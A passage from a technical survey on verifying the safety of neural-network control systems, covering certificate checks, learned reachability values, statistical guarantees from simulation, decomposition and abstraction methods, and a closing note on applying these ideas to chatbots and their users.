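Finding a certificate means searching an enormous space of functions, but the search can use guesswork, heuristics and unreliable training because the proof depends only on the final check. A bad training run wastes time but can't produce a false guarantee, as long as the verifier is sound. The check involves only one control step, so errors do not build up over the horizon. For the cruise controller, an enclosure method has to pass through the network fifty times to cover five seconds, while a certificate check passes through it once for each piece of the region and covers all time.

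This is an advantage, but the check can be hard. Yarbrough and colleagues prove that deciding whether a given ReLU network satisfies the Lyapunov conditions is co-NP-complete. Violations therefore have short proofs, but a neural certificate, which is supposed to be a short proof of safety, may need a very long proof that it is valid.

Checking these functions takes much longer as the number of state variables grows, because the check has to cover the whole region. In the experiments of Li and colleagues, the time rose from about four seconds with two variables to 21 hours with four. Vertovec and colleagues checked control barrier functions for two systems with control inputs. The check needed 4,608 pieces and 6 seconds for the system with two state variables, and 3.0 million pieces and 36 minutes for the one with four. An enclosure, by contrast, only has to cover the states that trajectories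 from the starting set can visit. CORA could handle a quadrotor with 12 variables in this way. For their own 12-variable quadrotor, Li and colleagues could only run simulations, in which all of the more than one million trajectories converged. *Universal Approximation of Maximal Lyapunov Functions with Anchored Neural Networks* (2026) likewise offers only numerical tests for a ten-variable system, and describes formal verification at that size as a challenge for current tools.

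A failed search for a certificate does not prove that the system is unsafe. In the opening example, the state x = 1.9 is a counterexample to the interval from −1.9 to 1.9 as a certificate, since it can lead to 1.95. But the system never goes beyond 2 from there, so it still meets the safety requirement if failure starts at 2.5. Neural certificates also fail for systems that meet their requirements, often because of how the certificates were trained. Li and colleagues choose training states from both sides of the estimated boundary of the region of attraction. For the cart and pole, every run with this method led to a verified certificate, while no run did when they drew the states at random.

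A valid certificate can also cover too small a region to be useful. The Lyapunov condition applies only where L(x) < ρ, so training can satisfy it by making L large almost everywhere, which leaves a tiny region around the equilibrium. Shi and colleagues add a term to the training objective that favors a larger region. For the cart and pole, one earlier method, which used a discrete-time model, certified a region with an average volume of 0.021, against 306 for Li and colleagues. As four-dimensional cubes, these would have sides of about 0.4 and 4.2. Both controllers count as verified, but a pole that starts outside the smaller region has no guarantee, and a safety filter built on that region would have to intervene after very small deviations.

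## Learned safety values and statistical guarantees

The certificate checks described above could take more than two days with only six state variables. For larger systems, engineers often train a neural network to approximate the safety value function V itself, then test the result on random starting states. This works with ten or more variables, but the guarantee is statistical.

### Training on the equation

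A grid stores V at every grid point, while a network computes V from the state and time, so the network's storage depends on its number of weights. Ordinary training would need examples of correct values, which nobody has for a large system. *DeepReach* (Bansal and Tomlin, 2020) instead uses the Hamilton-Jacobi equation as the training signal. A computer can calculate the network's derivatives at any state and use them to find the residual, which is how far the left-hand side of the equation is from zero. Each training step samples about 65,000 random states and adjusts the weights to reduce the residual. A constant V below every margin also has a residual of zero, so the training objective includes a second term that penalizes differences between V and ℓ at the end of the horizon. Training starts there and gradually moves to earlier times.

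The network uses sine activation functions, where most networks use ReLU. A ReLU network's slopes are constant within each piece, which makes it poorly suited to an equation that involves slopes. In Bansal and Tomlin's tests, the alternatives to sine had errors about ten times larger.

| Problem | State variables | Training time | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two vehicles, relative position and heading | 3 | 16 hours | 0.43% of the volume misclassified |
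| The same two vehicles, described separately | 6 | 17 hours | About the same |
| One pursuer and two evaders | 9 | 20 hours | No exact solution to compare with |
| Two cars passing a stranded car | 10 | 25 hours | No exact solution to compare with |

Going from three variables to six, which would make a grid a million times larger, added only an hour of training. This comparison overstates how well the method scales, because the six-variable problem is the three-variable one in different coordinates and its value function is no more complicated. Bansal and Tomlin do not expect the method to escape the curse of dimensionality in general. They suggest that the value functions of many robots have some simpler structure that a network can exploit.

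Unlike smaller calculations, the nine-variable result shows that the pursuer can, from some positions, force the two evaders to collide with each other, even though each pair of vehicles, taken alone, could stay apart. More recently, *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control* (2026) reports accurate value functions on benchmark problems with up to 80 dimensions. Its method compares the learned value after different candidate actions instead of using slopes.

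### Why safety learning needs a discount

Reinforcement learning estimates values from a system's real or simulated steps. For safety, the natural update is the Isaacs equation, here without a disturbance. A grid computation avoids that equation's false solutions by starting from V = ℓ, but a network starts from random weights and makes errors at every update, so it could converge to any of these false solutions.

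Fisac, Lugovoy and colleagues (2019), in *Bridging Hamilton-Jacobi safety analysis and reinforcement learning*, solved this with the discounted safety Bellman equation, where γ is a number slightly below 1:

V(x) = (1 − γ)·ℓ(x) + γ·min{ ℓ(x), max over u of V(f(x, u)) }

Suppose two candidate functions differ by at most D at any point. Taking a minimum or a maximum can't increase that difference, and the factor γ shrinks it, so after one update they differ by at most γD. This makes the update a contraction, so the equation has exactly one solution, and repeated updates approach it from any starting function. Fisac and colleagues used the equation to learn safe sets for simulated systems with up to 18 state variables. *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a version with a worst-case disturbance.

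Discounting changes the answer, though, because γ can be read as the probability that the run continues after each step, so failures far in the future count for less. Take the car travelling at 20 m/s, 30 metres from stopped traffic, with ten steps per second. It can't avoid the collision, and its true value is −10.

| γ | Discounted value of the doomed car | Updates needed to shrink an error tenfold |
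|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | +16.2 | 22 |
| 0.99 | −5.0 | 230 |
| 0.999 | −9.5 | 2,302 |

With γ = 0.9, the equation has a unique solution and learning is fast, but the solution classifies a car that is bound to crash as safe. The discounted value is never below the true one, so any error it introduces overstates safety. The usual remedy is to raise γ towards 1 during training, which makes learning slower and less stable.

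Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *λ-Reachability*, use separate parameters to set how far ahead the update looks and to keep it a contraction. The update takes the worst margin over a random number of recorded steps and only sometimes includes the network's estimate of what comes after. They used it to predict falls and collisions for a humanoid robot with 37 degrees of freedom, and it located the boundary of the safe set better than one-step updates did. *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function* (2026) proposes a different discounted equation, designed so that the sign of the solution stays correct.

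### What a small residual leaves open

A trained network satisfies its equation approximately, at the states sampled in training. Even an exact fit at those states would not be enough to guarantee safety. Suppose a robot drifts towards a wall whose gap is half a metre too narrow on each side, and it can steer sideways at up to 1 m/s. When the robot is y metres off centre with τ seconds left, its best possible margin at the wall is −0.5 if it can reach the centre in time and lower otherwise, so no state is safe.

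The function W = −0.5 − |y| + τ has the right value at the wall and satisfies the equation everywhere except at y = 0, where it has a crease. Off the centre line, steering towards the centre raises W by 1 per second while the passage of time lowers it by 1, as the equation requires. A random sample almost never lands exactly on y = 0. Yet for a centred robot one second from the wall, W is +0.5, which means "safe". A smooth network that approximates W would have a large residual in a narrow band around the centre line, and training could easily miss it.

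Jang and Xiao prove that, when there is no disturbance, any reasonably regular function that has the right final values and satisfies the equation almost everywhere is at or above the true V. Such errors, at creases that sampling misses, therefore make the function too optimistic.

The learned value and the policy derived from it can also fail separately. In one test, a DeepReach network controlled a ten-variable quadrotor in a large room full of spheres. Almost all the states it marked as safe were safe, with at most 0.7% in doubt. But when the quadrotor followed the network's policy from those states, it collided in 13% of the runs.

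### Counting clean simulations

Testing can provide a statistical guarantee about what fraction of states is unsafe, though not that every state is safe. For a given policy and set of states, N starting states are drawn independently from a probability distribution over the set, such as the uniform one, and the policy is simulated from each. If no run fails, the test gives a statistical upper bound on the unsafe fraction under that distribution.

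Let p be the unknown probability that a random start leads to failure. The chance that all N runs succeed is (1 − p)^N. If p were larger than some limit ε, this chance would be below (1 − ε)^N. So if N is large enough that

(1 − ε)^N ≤ β

then a clean test could occur with probability at most β whenever p exceeds ε. One therefore says, with confidence 1 − β, that the violation probability is at most ε. For ε = 0.001 and β = 10⁻⁶, N is 13,809.

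The number of simulations needed does not depend on the system's dimension, so a system with 80 variables needs as many as one with two, although each takes a little longer. The policy can be a network of any size. If the starting states of the million successful trajectories of the 12-variable quadrotor in the previous section were independent draws, those trajectories would limit the failure probability to 14 in a million at the same confidence.

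The confidence describes the test procedure. If many engineers tested policies with p above 0.001 in this way, at most one in a million would get a clean result. Raising the confidence takes few extra runs because N grows with the logarithm of 1/β, but reducing ε takes many more because N is roughly proportional to 1/ε.

The method avoids the curse of dimensionality because, in high dimensions, a region can be wide in every direction and still occupy little volume. In nine dimensions, a region 46% as wide as the whole set in every direction occupies only 0.1% of the set's volume. An unsafe region of that size could therefore exist even after a clean test with ε = 0.001.

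Liu, Tabbara and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Sampling-Based Reachability*, prove that ruling out such pockets brings back the exponential growth. They bound the number of random trajectories needed to map a reachable set to within a distance r everywhere. Suppose r is a tenth of the starting set's radius and nearby trajectories can move apart by a factor of e (about 2.7) over the horizon. For 95% confidence, their bound requires at least 2,900 trajectories with three variables and 18 billion with nine. This is a worst case over a class of systems, and some systems need far fewer.

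### Trimming a learned safe set

A learned safe set rarely passes such a test at the first attempt. Lin and Bansal (2022), in *Generating Formal Safety Assurances for High-Dimensional Reachability*, remove the unreliable part using the scenario approach, which replaces a condition on infinitely many cases with the same condition on a random sample of them. Their procedure looks for a threshold c such that the states with a learned value above c are safe:

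1. Draw N states from the current set and simulate the learned policy from each.
2. If some runs fail, raise c to the highest learned value among the failed starts, which removes all of them from the set.
3. Repeat with fresh samples until a whole batch succeeds.

The fresh samples matter because a set chosen to exclude the failures in one batch will always appear safe when tested on that batch. Lin and Bansal chose ε = 0.001 and β = 10⁻¹⁶, for which their formula gives N = 75,683, while the exact calculation above would need 36,823. The procedure usually finished in three or four rounds.

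The method removed nothing from a well-trained safe set for a steering car with three state variables, but it removed 26% for three such cars with nine variables in total. Of a further million simulations from the remaining set, five failed. This result bounds the failure probability at about 26 in a million with confidence 1 − 10⁻⁶, which is 40 times stronger than the target guarantee.

A single failed start with a high learned value can force the procedure to discard a large volume of good states. Lin and Bansal later allowed some failures. If k of the N runs fail, the condition becomes

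Σ (from i = 0 to k) of C(N, i)·εⁱ·(1 − ε)^(N−i) ≤ β

where C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i runs out of N. The sum is the probability of seeing k failures or fewer if the true rate is ε, and for k = 0 it reduces to the earlier formula. With ε = 0.001 and β = 10⁻⁶, allowing one failure raises N from 13,809 to about 16,700. For the three cars, accepting a guarantee of 99.974% instead of 99.999% increased the certified share of the state space from 0.56 to 0.81.

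Conformal prediction, a general method for attaching error rates to a model's predictions, reaches the same result by ranking simulated starts by a score, here their smallest margin. A new start from the same distribution is equally likely to take any place in the ranking, so if k of N runs failed, it is safe with probability at least (N − k)/(N + 1). That probability is an average over possible test samples. A confidence level that applies to one sample requires the binomial sum above, and Lin and Bansal prove that this form of conformal prediction is a special case of the scenario approach. In one test of the three cars, 731 of 3,684,118 runs failed, so at least 99.979% of the set is safe with 90% confidence. *Probably Approximately Correct Guarantees for Data-Driven Reachability Analysis* (2026) compares both approaches with the holdout method, which tests a finished set on new data.

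If too many runs fail, the network itself has to improve. Lin and Bansal retrained their network on the simulated outcomes, penalising optimistic errors a thousand times more heavily than cautious ones. The table gives the share of the state space they could certify as at least 99.99% safe.

| System | State variables | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three cars avoiding each other | 9 | 0.782 | 0.800 |
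| Rocket reaching a landing zone | 6 | 0.334 | 0.366 |
| The same rocket with no-go zones | 6 | 0 | 0.19 |

### Testing near the current state

A test of the whole state space runs most of its simulations from states that the system will never visit. *From Global to Local* (Smith, Deglurkar and colleagues, 2026) combines a coarse global test with a local one during operation. In its simulated race, a drone with a 12-variable state must overtake another and pass through a gate. Inside the globally certified region, the drone follows its learned policy. Outside it, the program draws a ball around the nearest point on the region's boundary, simulates flights from 158 starting states in the ball, shrinks the ball to exclude any failures, and tests again. If the current state is in a ball that passes, the learned policy stays in control. Otherwise, a conventional planner tries to steer the drone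 back to a certified region, but isn't guaranteed to succeed.

Over 500 random starts, this combination won the race safely more often than any alternative Smith and colleagues tried. But to keep up with the race, they set ε = 0.1 and β = 0.001, so up to one in ten starts in a certified region may be unsafe. For a ball that passes with no failures, the exact formula gives a tighter limit of 4.3%, which is still high for a drone. The average decision took 126 milliseconds, longer than the 100-millisecond control step, so the program is not yet fast enough for a real race.

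### Learning to err on the safe side

Less trimming is needed if the network's errors are already cautious. Two papers from November 2026 train the network towards a subsolution, a function W that satisfies inequalities instead of an equation. W must never exceed the margin ℓ, and wherever W is at least zero, some action must keep W from falling, whatever the disturbance does. Every state with W ≥ 0 is then safe, because the system can follow the actions that keep W from falling, and the margin, which is never below W, stays nonnegative too.

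A network can satisfy the condition on the margin by construction. Its output is ℓ minus the product of the remaining time and a positive number, so W can't exceed ℓ whatever the weights are. The network has to learn the other condition in training, through a penalty that applies only to violations. A function that marks every state as unsafe would also avoid the penalty, so Jang and Xiao reward the network for high values of W.

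*ConDR* (Givens, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) requires W to satisfy the second condition with a margin m. The paper proves that the exact solution of this stricter problem is below V by at most m times the remaining time. A function that meets the stricter condition everywhere remains valid when the model of the motion is slightly wrong, as long as the error stays within a limit set by m. In tests with 3, 6, 9 and 13 state variables, the paper's networks marked fewer unsafe states as safe and led to fewer collisions than DeepReach and a later variant.

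Jang and Xiao trained one network to handle any arrangement of round obstacles. For a steering car in nine kinds of scene, it recovered between 96.7% and 99.9% of the true safe set. It marked no unsafe state as safe, within the accuracy of the reference grid, and no runs ended in a collision. With six competing methods, up to 14.6% of runs did. For the ten-variable quadrotor, the collision rate was between 0.004% and 0.16%, compared with 0.10% to 13.2% for DeepReach networks trained separately for each scene. Among dense obstacles, the network's conservative estimates reduced the recovered share of the safe set to 79%.

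The benefit is clearest after trimming with the 75,683-run procedure. When Jang and Xiao applied it to every method, their network kept 90% of the safe set in a cluttered scene, compared with 72% for the best competing network. In the quadrotor's large room, their network could still mark 78% of states as safe, while DeepReach could mark only 4%.

Neither paper proves its trained networks safe. Jang and Xiao write that "no formal soundness is asserted", and Givens and colleagues note that a finite sample gives only a probabilistic estimate of the worst violation. A sound verifier could provide a proof by checking the inequality everywhere, but this requires heavy computation in high dimensions, as the previous section described. *Certified Approximate Reachability (CARe)* (2025) takes this approach, with formal error bounds on learned reachable sets.

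### Every state, most states, every disturbance

The word "guarantee" covers three different claims in this literature.

| Claim | What would refute it | What can establish it |
|---|---|---|
| Safe from every state in the set | One unsafe state | A sound check of the whole set |
| Safe from at least 99.9% of states | Unsafe states on more than 0.1% of the volume | Random simulations, at a stated confidence |
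| Safe against every allowed disturbance | One harmful sequence of disturbances | A calculation that takes the worst case at each step |

Random testing does not establish safety against every disturbance, even from a single state. Suppose the car whose brakes deliver between 4 and 5 m/s² is travelling at 20 m/s, 47 metres from the traffic. If each simulation draws a new braking strength every tenth of a second, the variations average out, and the car stops after about 44 metres in nearly every run. Millions of runs might contain no failure. But if the brakes deliver 4 m/s² throughout, which the model allows, the car needs 50 metres to stop and hits the traffic at almost 5 m/s.

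Lin and Bansal tested models without disturbances. Their three-car result assumes that all the cars follow the learned policy and try to avoid each other, and they leave worst-case disturbances to future work. Adding an opponent trained to cause collisions would test the policy against that opponent only, and a better one might still cause a collision. Subsolutions have an advantage here because, for most mechanical systems, a formula gives the exact worst disturbance at each state. Only the states then need checking, but the inequality has to hold at every point along a trajectory, so knowing that it holds at 99.9% of points isn't enough.

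### When the samples are the wrong ones

The violation probability is defined over the distribution from which the test states were drawn, but a system in operation visits states with a different distribution. Smith and colleagues acknowledge this limitation of their own bounds. A safety filter makes the mismatch worse because it leaves the driving policy's actions unchanged until the system reaches the edge of the safe set, where errors in the learned value matter most. In Jang and Xiao's sparse quadrotor scenes, 0.01% of all runs ended in a collision, compared with about 0.3% of runs that started within half a metre of an obstacle.

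Limiting the mismatch between test and operation is a partial remedy. If no group of states is more than 100 times as likely in operation as in the test, the violation probability is at most 100 times ε. With ε = 0.001 that bound is 10%, so the test would need a much smaller ε. *Conformalized Data-Driven Reachability Analysis with PAC Guarantees* (2026) points to a weighted form of conformal prediction that corrects for the mismatch exactly if one knows how much more likely each state is in operation than in the test. *Data-driven Reachable Set Estimation with Tunable Adversarial and Wasserstein Distributional Guarantees* (2026) extends the scenario approach to distributions within a chosen distance of the tested one. Both need information about future operation, which is hard to get when people adapt to the system. A simpler precaution is to detect unfamiliar inputs. The car network of Jang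 and Xiao marked unsafe states as safe in only one cluttered scene. All 784 of those states involved obstacle arrangements outside the network's training range, which an automatic range check can flag.

A low failure probability may still be too high for a system that runs often. A robot that starts a thousand tasks a day with ε = 0.001 could fail once a day without contradicting its guarantee. Limiting the probability to one in a billion takes 13.8 billion simulations without a failure. This is feasible for a simple model, since a thousand processors would finish in about four hours if each simulation took a millisecond. At that level, however, errors in the model are likely to matter more than the remaining statistical uncertainty. The bound also counts a scrape and a fatal crash equally, so engineers should test severe failures separately, with a smaller ε.

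If an adversary can choose the starting state, the statistical guarantee gives no protection, because the adversary needs only one unsafe state. In the aircraft system ACAS Xu, for example, a backward search quickly found collisions that random simulation almost never produced. Developers can run such searches themselves. When Jang and Xiao searched for violations during training and added them to the data, the rate of violations on new test points fell from 0.22% to 0.08%. In experiments by Liu and colleagues, adversarial sampling also reduced the number of samples needed, but that number still grew with dimension in the same way. A failed search is evidence that violations are hard to find, but only a proof that covers every state is enough against a capable adversary.

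## Splitting a system up or replacing it with a smaller model

Random simulations can avoid the curse of dimensionality, but they cannot prove that a property holds in every state. To make such a proof tractable, one can divide the system into parts and verify each separately, or replace the system with a simpler model and verify that. Both methods reduce the computation but introduce an error that the proof has to account for.

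### Four small grids instead of one large one

At 100 points per variable, a single grid for four steering cars has 10^24 points. A grid for one car has 10^6, so four separate grids have only four million points in total. Dividing a system this way is called decomposition.

Analysing each car separately loses nothing if the cars do not affect each other. If they do, the analysis of one car has no variables for the others, so it can only treat their influence as a worst-case disturbance. Suppose one car follows another, both travel at 20 m/s, both can brake at 5 m/s², and the driver behind reacts instantly. An analysis of the two cars together shows that almost any gap is enough, because they need the same distance to stop. An analysis of the following car alone, which assumes only that the car in front never reverses, has to allow for that car stopping instantly, and so requires a gap of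 40 metres. Adding the front car's speed to this analysis would reduce the required gap but make the grid a hundred times larger.

Leaving an influence out altogether is worse. In Bansal and Tomlin's example, a pursuer can force two evaders to collide, and analysing the vehicles two at a time would have missed this.

### Contracts between the parts

An assume-guarantee contract specifies which inputs a part must be able to cope with (the assumption) and how it must then behave (the guarantee). To prove the whole system safe, one checks that each part meets its contract and that the guarantees of the parts cover each other's assumptions. A simple example has two parts with one variable each:

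x(t+1) = 0.5·x(t) + 0.2·y(t)

y(t+1) = 0.5·y(t) + 0.2·x(t)

The contract for x is that it stays between −1 and 1 as long as y does, and the contract for y is the same with the roles reversed. The check for x treats y as a disturbance:

|0.5x + 0.2y| ≤ 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7

The check for y gives the same result, so both contracts hold. The two guarantees rely on each other, but the argument isn't circular because each guarantee at step t + 1 relies only on the assumptions at step t. By induction, if both variables start within the limits, they stay within them at every later step. The unused 0.3 leaves room for an outside disturbance of that size.

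The same contracts fail for a system with stronger influences:

x(t+1) = 0.5·x(t) + 0.6·y(t)

y(t+1) = 0.5·y(t) − 0.6·x(t)

Here the check gives 0.5 + 0.6 = 1.1, and x does reach 1.1 from x = y = 1. But the system is stable, because each step rotates the state by about 50 degrees and multiplies its distance from zero by √(0.5² + 0.6²) ≈ 0.78, the modulus of the system's eigenvalues. If both variables start between −1 and 1, neither ever exceeds 1.1 in magnitude.

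Other limits do not help, because keeping x within a and y within b would require 0.6b ≤ 0.5a and 0.6a ≤ 0.5b, and no positive a and b satisfy both. Even if failure only began at 1.5, no pair of separate limits would prove this system safe. The circle x² + y² ≤ 2 would, because it contains all the starting states and the system never leaves it. In the circle, the range allowed for x depends on the current value of y. Separate limits lose this connection, as interval calculations do.

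### The small-gain condition

In the weakly coupled system, x halves at each step and y adds at most 0.2 times its own size to x. In the long run, x is at most 0.2/(1 − 0.5) = 0.4 times the largest value of y, so the gain from y to x is 0.4. The gain from x to y is also 0.4. The small-gain condition requires the product of the gains around the loop to be below 1. The weakly coupled system meets it, with a product of 0.4 · 0.4 = 0.16. The rotating system does not, because both gains are 1.2 and their product is 1.44.

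One influence may be strong if the influence in the other direction is weak. For example, gains of 2 and 0.3 meet the condition, and the contracts then hold if the limit for x is twice the limit for y.

Grüne (2020), in *Computing Lyapunov functions using deep neural networks*, uses a version for nonlinear systems in continuous time. Each part has its own Lyapunov function, which would fall if the part were left alone. The other parts can slow this fall or reverse it, by an amount that depends on their own Lyapunov functions. If these influences are small enough, the whole system has a Lyapunov function of the form

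V(x) = V₁(z₁) + V₂(z₂) + … + Vₛ(zₛ)

where z₁ to zₛ are the states of the parts, so each term depends on only one part.

The small-gain condition is sufficient for such a sum to exist, but not necessary. The rotating system fails the condition, yet x² + y², which has one term per variable, falls to 61% of its previous value at every step because the xy terms cancel.

### Small enough to store, but hard to find and check

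A neural network can represent such a sum with relatively few neurons. Grüne proves that the number of neurons needed for an accuracy of ε grows at most in proportion to n^(d+1)·ε^(−d), where n is the number of state variables and d is the number in the largest part. For arbitrary functions with a similar limit on their slopes, the number of neurons grows like ε^(−n). The table ignores constant factors and takes ε = 0.1 and d = 2.

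| State variables | Arbitrary function | Sum over parts |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10^10 | 10^5 |
| 100 | 10^100 | 10^8 |

The number still grows exponentially with the size of the largest part, so the theorem doesn't help with a system that can't be split into small parts. It also proves only that a suitable network exists. An earlier, shorter paper, *Overcoming the curse of dimensionality for approximating Lyapunov functions* (Grüne, 2020), limits the claim to "storage requirement" and leaves the training method open.

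Whether training found a Lyapunov function depended on the objective. Grüne tested a system with two variables for which V = x₁² + x₂² + 13x₂⁴ is a valid Lyapunov function. When the objective required V to fall at exactly a prescribed rate, training failed, and the learned function's minimum was not at the equilibrium. The function that falls at exactly that rate need not be a sum over parts, so this network may be unable to represent it. Training succeeded in 48 seconds when the objective instead required V to fall at least that fast.

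With the same objective, Grüne trained a network for a ten-variable system made up of five weakly coupled pairs. A random change of coordinates mixed all ten variables, so the pairs no longer showed in the equations. The network had 2,671 adjustable parameters and an extra layer that could undo the mixing. Training took 266 seconds on a laptop.

The trained function still has to be verified. It met the conditions, to within a small tolerance, at 400,000 random points, but a grid with that many points in ten dimensions has fewer than four per variable. Grüne believes the function is valid except very close to the equilibrium, but writes that it is unclear how to verify this rigorously. Although V is a sum of functions of the separate parts, its rate of change doesn't split up the same way, because each part's motion depends on the others. Constructing a function for each part and then checking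 the small-gain condition would keep the individual calculations small, but Grüne describes checking that condition as difficult too. Newer verifiers have handled one favourable ten-variable system, the epidemic model of Yarbrough and colleagues.

### Smaller models with a known error

An abstraction is a simpler model whose behaviours include every behaviour of the original. As with an enclosure, if the abstraction is safe then so is the original, but an unsafe behaviour of the abstraction may be one that the original does not have.

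Approximate bisimulation relates the original system and the simpler model in both directions, with an explicit error bound ε. It pairs their states so that the quantities that matter for the requirement differ by at most ε in every pair, and whenever either system takes a step, the other can take one such that the resulting states are also paired. Each trajectory of either system then stays within ε of some trajectory of the other.

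Suppose a system has 12 variables but the requirement concerns only x. The other eleven affect x through a single term z, which a contract keeps between −1 and 1:

x(t+1) = 0.5·x(t) + 0.1·z(t)

The simpler model drops z and keeps one variable, m, with m(t+1) = 0.5·m(t). If x and m differ by at most 0.2, they still differ by at most 0.5·0.2 + 0.1 = 0.2 after the next step, so ε = 0.2.

The proof then has to enlarge the failure set by ε. For example, if ε is 0.2 and the original system fails when |x| > 2.5, the original is safe as long as |x| stays within 2.3 in the simpler model. If |x| exceeds 2.7 in the simpler model, the original fails too. If the largest value is between 2.3 and 2.7, the simpler model can't establish whether the original is safe.

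The bound depends on the loop as well as on the accuracy of each step. If the loop amplified deviations instead of halving them, the error could keep growing and soon make the simpler model useless.

One can also keep the error inside the model, as a disturbance of up to 0.1 per step. This enlarges the reachable set instead of the failure set. Abate, Edwards and Giacobbe (2023) use this method in *Neural Abstractions* to replace complicated equations of motion with a small ReLU network. They train the network with the same kind of counterexample loop that produces neural certificates. Here the solver looks for a state where the network's output differs from the true rate of change by more than a chosen bound. Once it proves that the region of interest contains no such state, the network plus a disturbance of up to that bound is an abstraction of the original system within the region.

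The result is a hybrid system with one affine mode per pattern of active neurons, which the tool SpaceEx can analyse. Few of the possible patterns occur. For example, the 26 neurons in the jet engine network allow 67 million patterns, but the hybrid system has only eight modes. The table compares the total time with that of Flow*, which works on the original equations.

| Model | Neurons | Modes | Neural abstraction | Flow* |
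|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jet engine | 26 | 8 | 215 s | 1.3 s |
| Steam governor | 12 | 29 | 219 s | 62 s |
| Exponential | 28 | 12 | 308 s | error too large, after 1,034 s |
| Water tank | 12 | 6 | 49 s | no result |
| Non-Lipschitz 1 | 10 | 12 | 19 s | no result |
| Non-Lipschitz 2 | 22 | 32 | 59 s | no result |

The method is slower where Flow* works well, but it also handles equations with unbounded slopes, such as a square root at zero. The network has as many state variables as the original model. The solver's search takes most of the time and limits the method to low-dimensional models. A closer approximation also tends to need more modes, which slows the later analysis. *On the Trade-off Between Efficiency and Precision of Neural Abstraction* (2023) measures both stages, building the abstract model and computing its reachable states.

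### A network in place of the camera

For a controller that works from camera images, there are no equations to approximate. Cai, Fan and Bak (2024) point out in *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* that "all images with a car five metres ahead" is not a precise mathematical set, because an image also depends on the weather, the car's appearance and everything else on the road. Following earlier work, they replace the camera with a generative network that produces an image from the state and a few latent variables, which are extra numbers that stand for everything else. In their emergency braking problem, the state is distance and speed, and there are four latent variables, so the verifier deals with six uncertain numbers in the first control step instead of about a thousand pixels.

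Cai and colleagues divided the states into 10,000 cells, each 0.6 metres by 0.3 m/s. When the verifier rounded the reachable set up to whole cells after every step, it could not prove any cell safe. A car 60 metres from the obstacle and moving at 0.3 m/s travels 1.5 centimetres in a 0.05-second control step. Rounding moves it a whole cell, or 60 centimetres, so in the calculation it reaches the obstacle within about a hundred steps. They therefore joined several steps into one large network and rounded less often. They could verify 384 cells by joining two steps and 2,669 by joining three. Running the controller at 5 Hz instead of 20 Hz reduced the share of undecided cells from 38.7% to 3.5%, although the car then braked slightly worse.

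In *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) later used the same generative network to settle every cell of the grayscale version. This took 1,043 hours on a graphics processor, all but about 13 of them on cells that the earlier method had left undecided. In the table, a cell is unsafe if a simulation found a collision in it.

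| Work | Images | Verified | Unsafe | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cai and colleagues | Grayscale | 2,669 | 3,463 | 3,868 |
| Akinwande and colleagues | Grayscale | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 |
| Akinwande and colleagues | Colour | 4,677 | 3,498 | 1,825 |

The complete result relies on a grayscale network that imitates the camera poorly. Its images have a structural similarity score of 0.449 against frames from the driving simulator, where 1 means identical. For the colour version, Akinwande and colleagues trained a new model that scores 0.823, compared with 0.489 for the earlier colour network, and has less than a hundredth as many parameters. The new model's latent variables are physical quantities such as the lighting, so a proof covers a stated range of conditions. The model allows these conditions to change at every control step, which is more conservative than real weather requires.

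Even this model's similarity to simulated frames has only been measured, and Akinwande and colleagues state that no formal guarantee connects the model to the camera. They also replaced the benchmark's attention-based perception network with a convolutional one. In ten hours of computation, they could verify 120 cells with the convolutional network but only 10 with an attention network of the original size, although the attention network estimates distances more than twice as accurately.

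*Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (Geng, Li and colleagues, 2025) removes the latent variables, so that each state produces exactly one image. The resulting bounds on the safety margin were 1.9 to 69 times narrower than with the older kind of generative network. Part of this gain comes from the fact that the model cannot represent two different images of the same state, such as one in sun and one in rain.

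The experiments also show that similarity between images is not the most useful measure of a model's quality. In one test problem, a model trained mainly to reproduce pixels produced trajectories that deviated from the real ones by 3.05% of the state range. Adding a penalty for differences in the controller's commands reduced this to 0.07%, but made the images slightly less accurate. Across four problems, the average deviation was between 0.07% and 4.45%. These are averages over 20 starting states, so they do not give an ε for enlarging the failure set.

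A proof about the real car would need a bound on how much the controller's command for any real image can differ from its command for some generated image in the same state. That difference could then enter the model as a disturbance. Random testing could show that the bound holds for 99.9% of images, but a braking run uses up to 238 images, so as many as 24% of runs could contain one that breaks the bound.

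| Method | What has to be true | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts | Each influence stays within its stated range | Proved, by checking every part |
| Grüne's ten-variable function | V falls everywhere outside the equilibrium | Sampled at 400,000 points |
| Neural abstraction | The network is within the bound throughout the region | Proved by a solver |
| Cai and colleagues | The generated images represent the real ones | Assumed |
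| Geng and colleagues | Trajectories stay close to the real ones | Sampled from 20 starting states |
| Akinwande and colleagues | Images match the camera's under the stated conditions | Sampled on simulated frames |

### Users and latent states

A large population of users can be split into separate systems, one per conversation, if the chatbot keeps no memory between users, its weights do not change, and the users do not influence each other. The number of users then adds almost nothing to the difficulty of verification. That difficulty still depends on the largest part, which here is a whole person together with the model.

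Users also influence each other, for instance when they share what they have read or when a company trains its next model on their conversations. Suppose each user's deviation from normal halves at every step, and each of 1,000 other users adds a fraction c of their own deviation. A contract that keeps every user's deviation within 1 requires 0.5 + 1,000c ≤ 1, so c can be at most 0.0005. If users react only to the average of the others, the contract can hold for any number of users. A rumour that each person passes on to several others behaves more like the first case, and its gain may well exceed 1.

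One could instead replace the population with a model of its average. With a million independent users, random differences largely cancel, but a news story that reaches everyone at once breaks that independence. The average is also the wrong quantity if the requirement is that no user is harmed.

A language model's latent state, the numerical summary of its inputs, has no obvious parts because each layer mixes its coordinates. A change of coordinates might reveal some, as in Grüne's ten-variable example, but his theorem assumes that the parts exist and are small. It also assumes an equilibrium, and a conversation has no obvious equilibrium.

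A tiny error in a smaller model of the latent state can also change which word the system chooses when two are almost equally likely, and the conversation then continues from a different text. An abstraction could allow both words, but the number of possible conversations would grow with every such choice. The result would also be hard to interpret if the latent variables have no known meaning. Akinwande and colleagues make this point about cameras, where an engineer cannot tell which real conditions a guarantee over a set of such variables covers.

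## Why the existing tools suit physical systems

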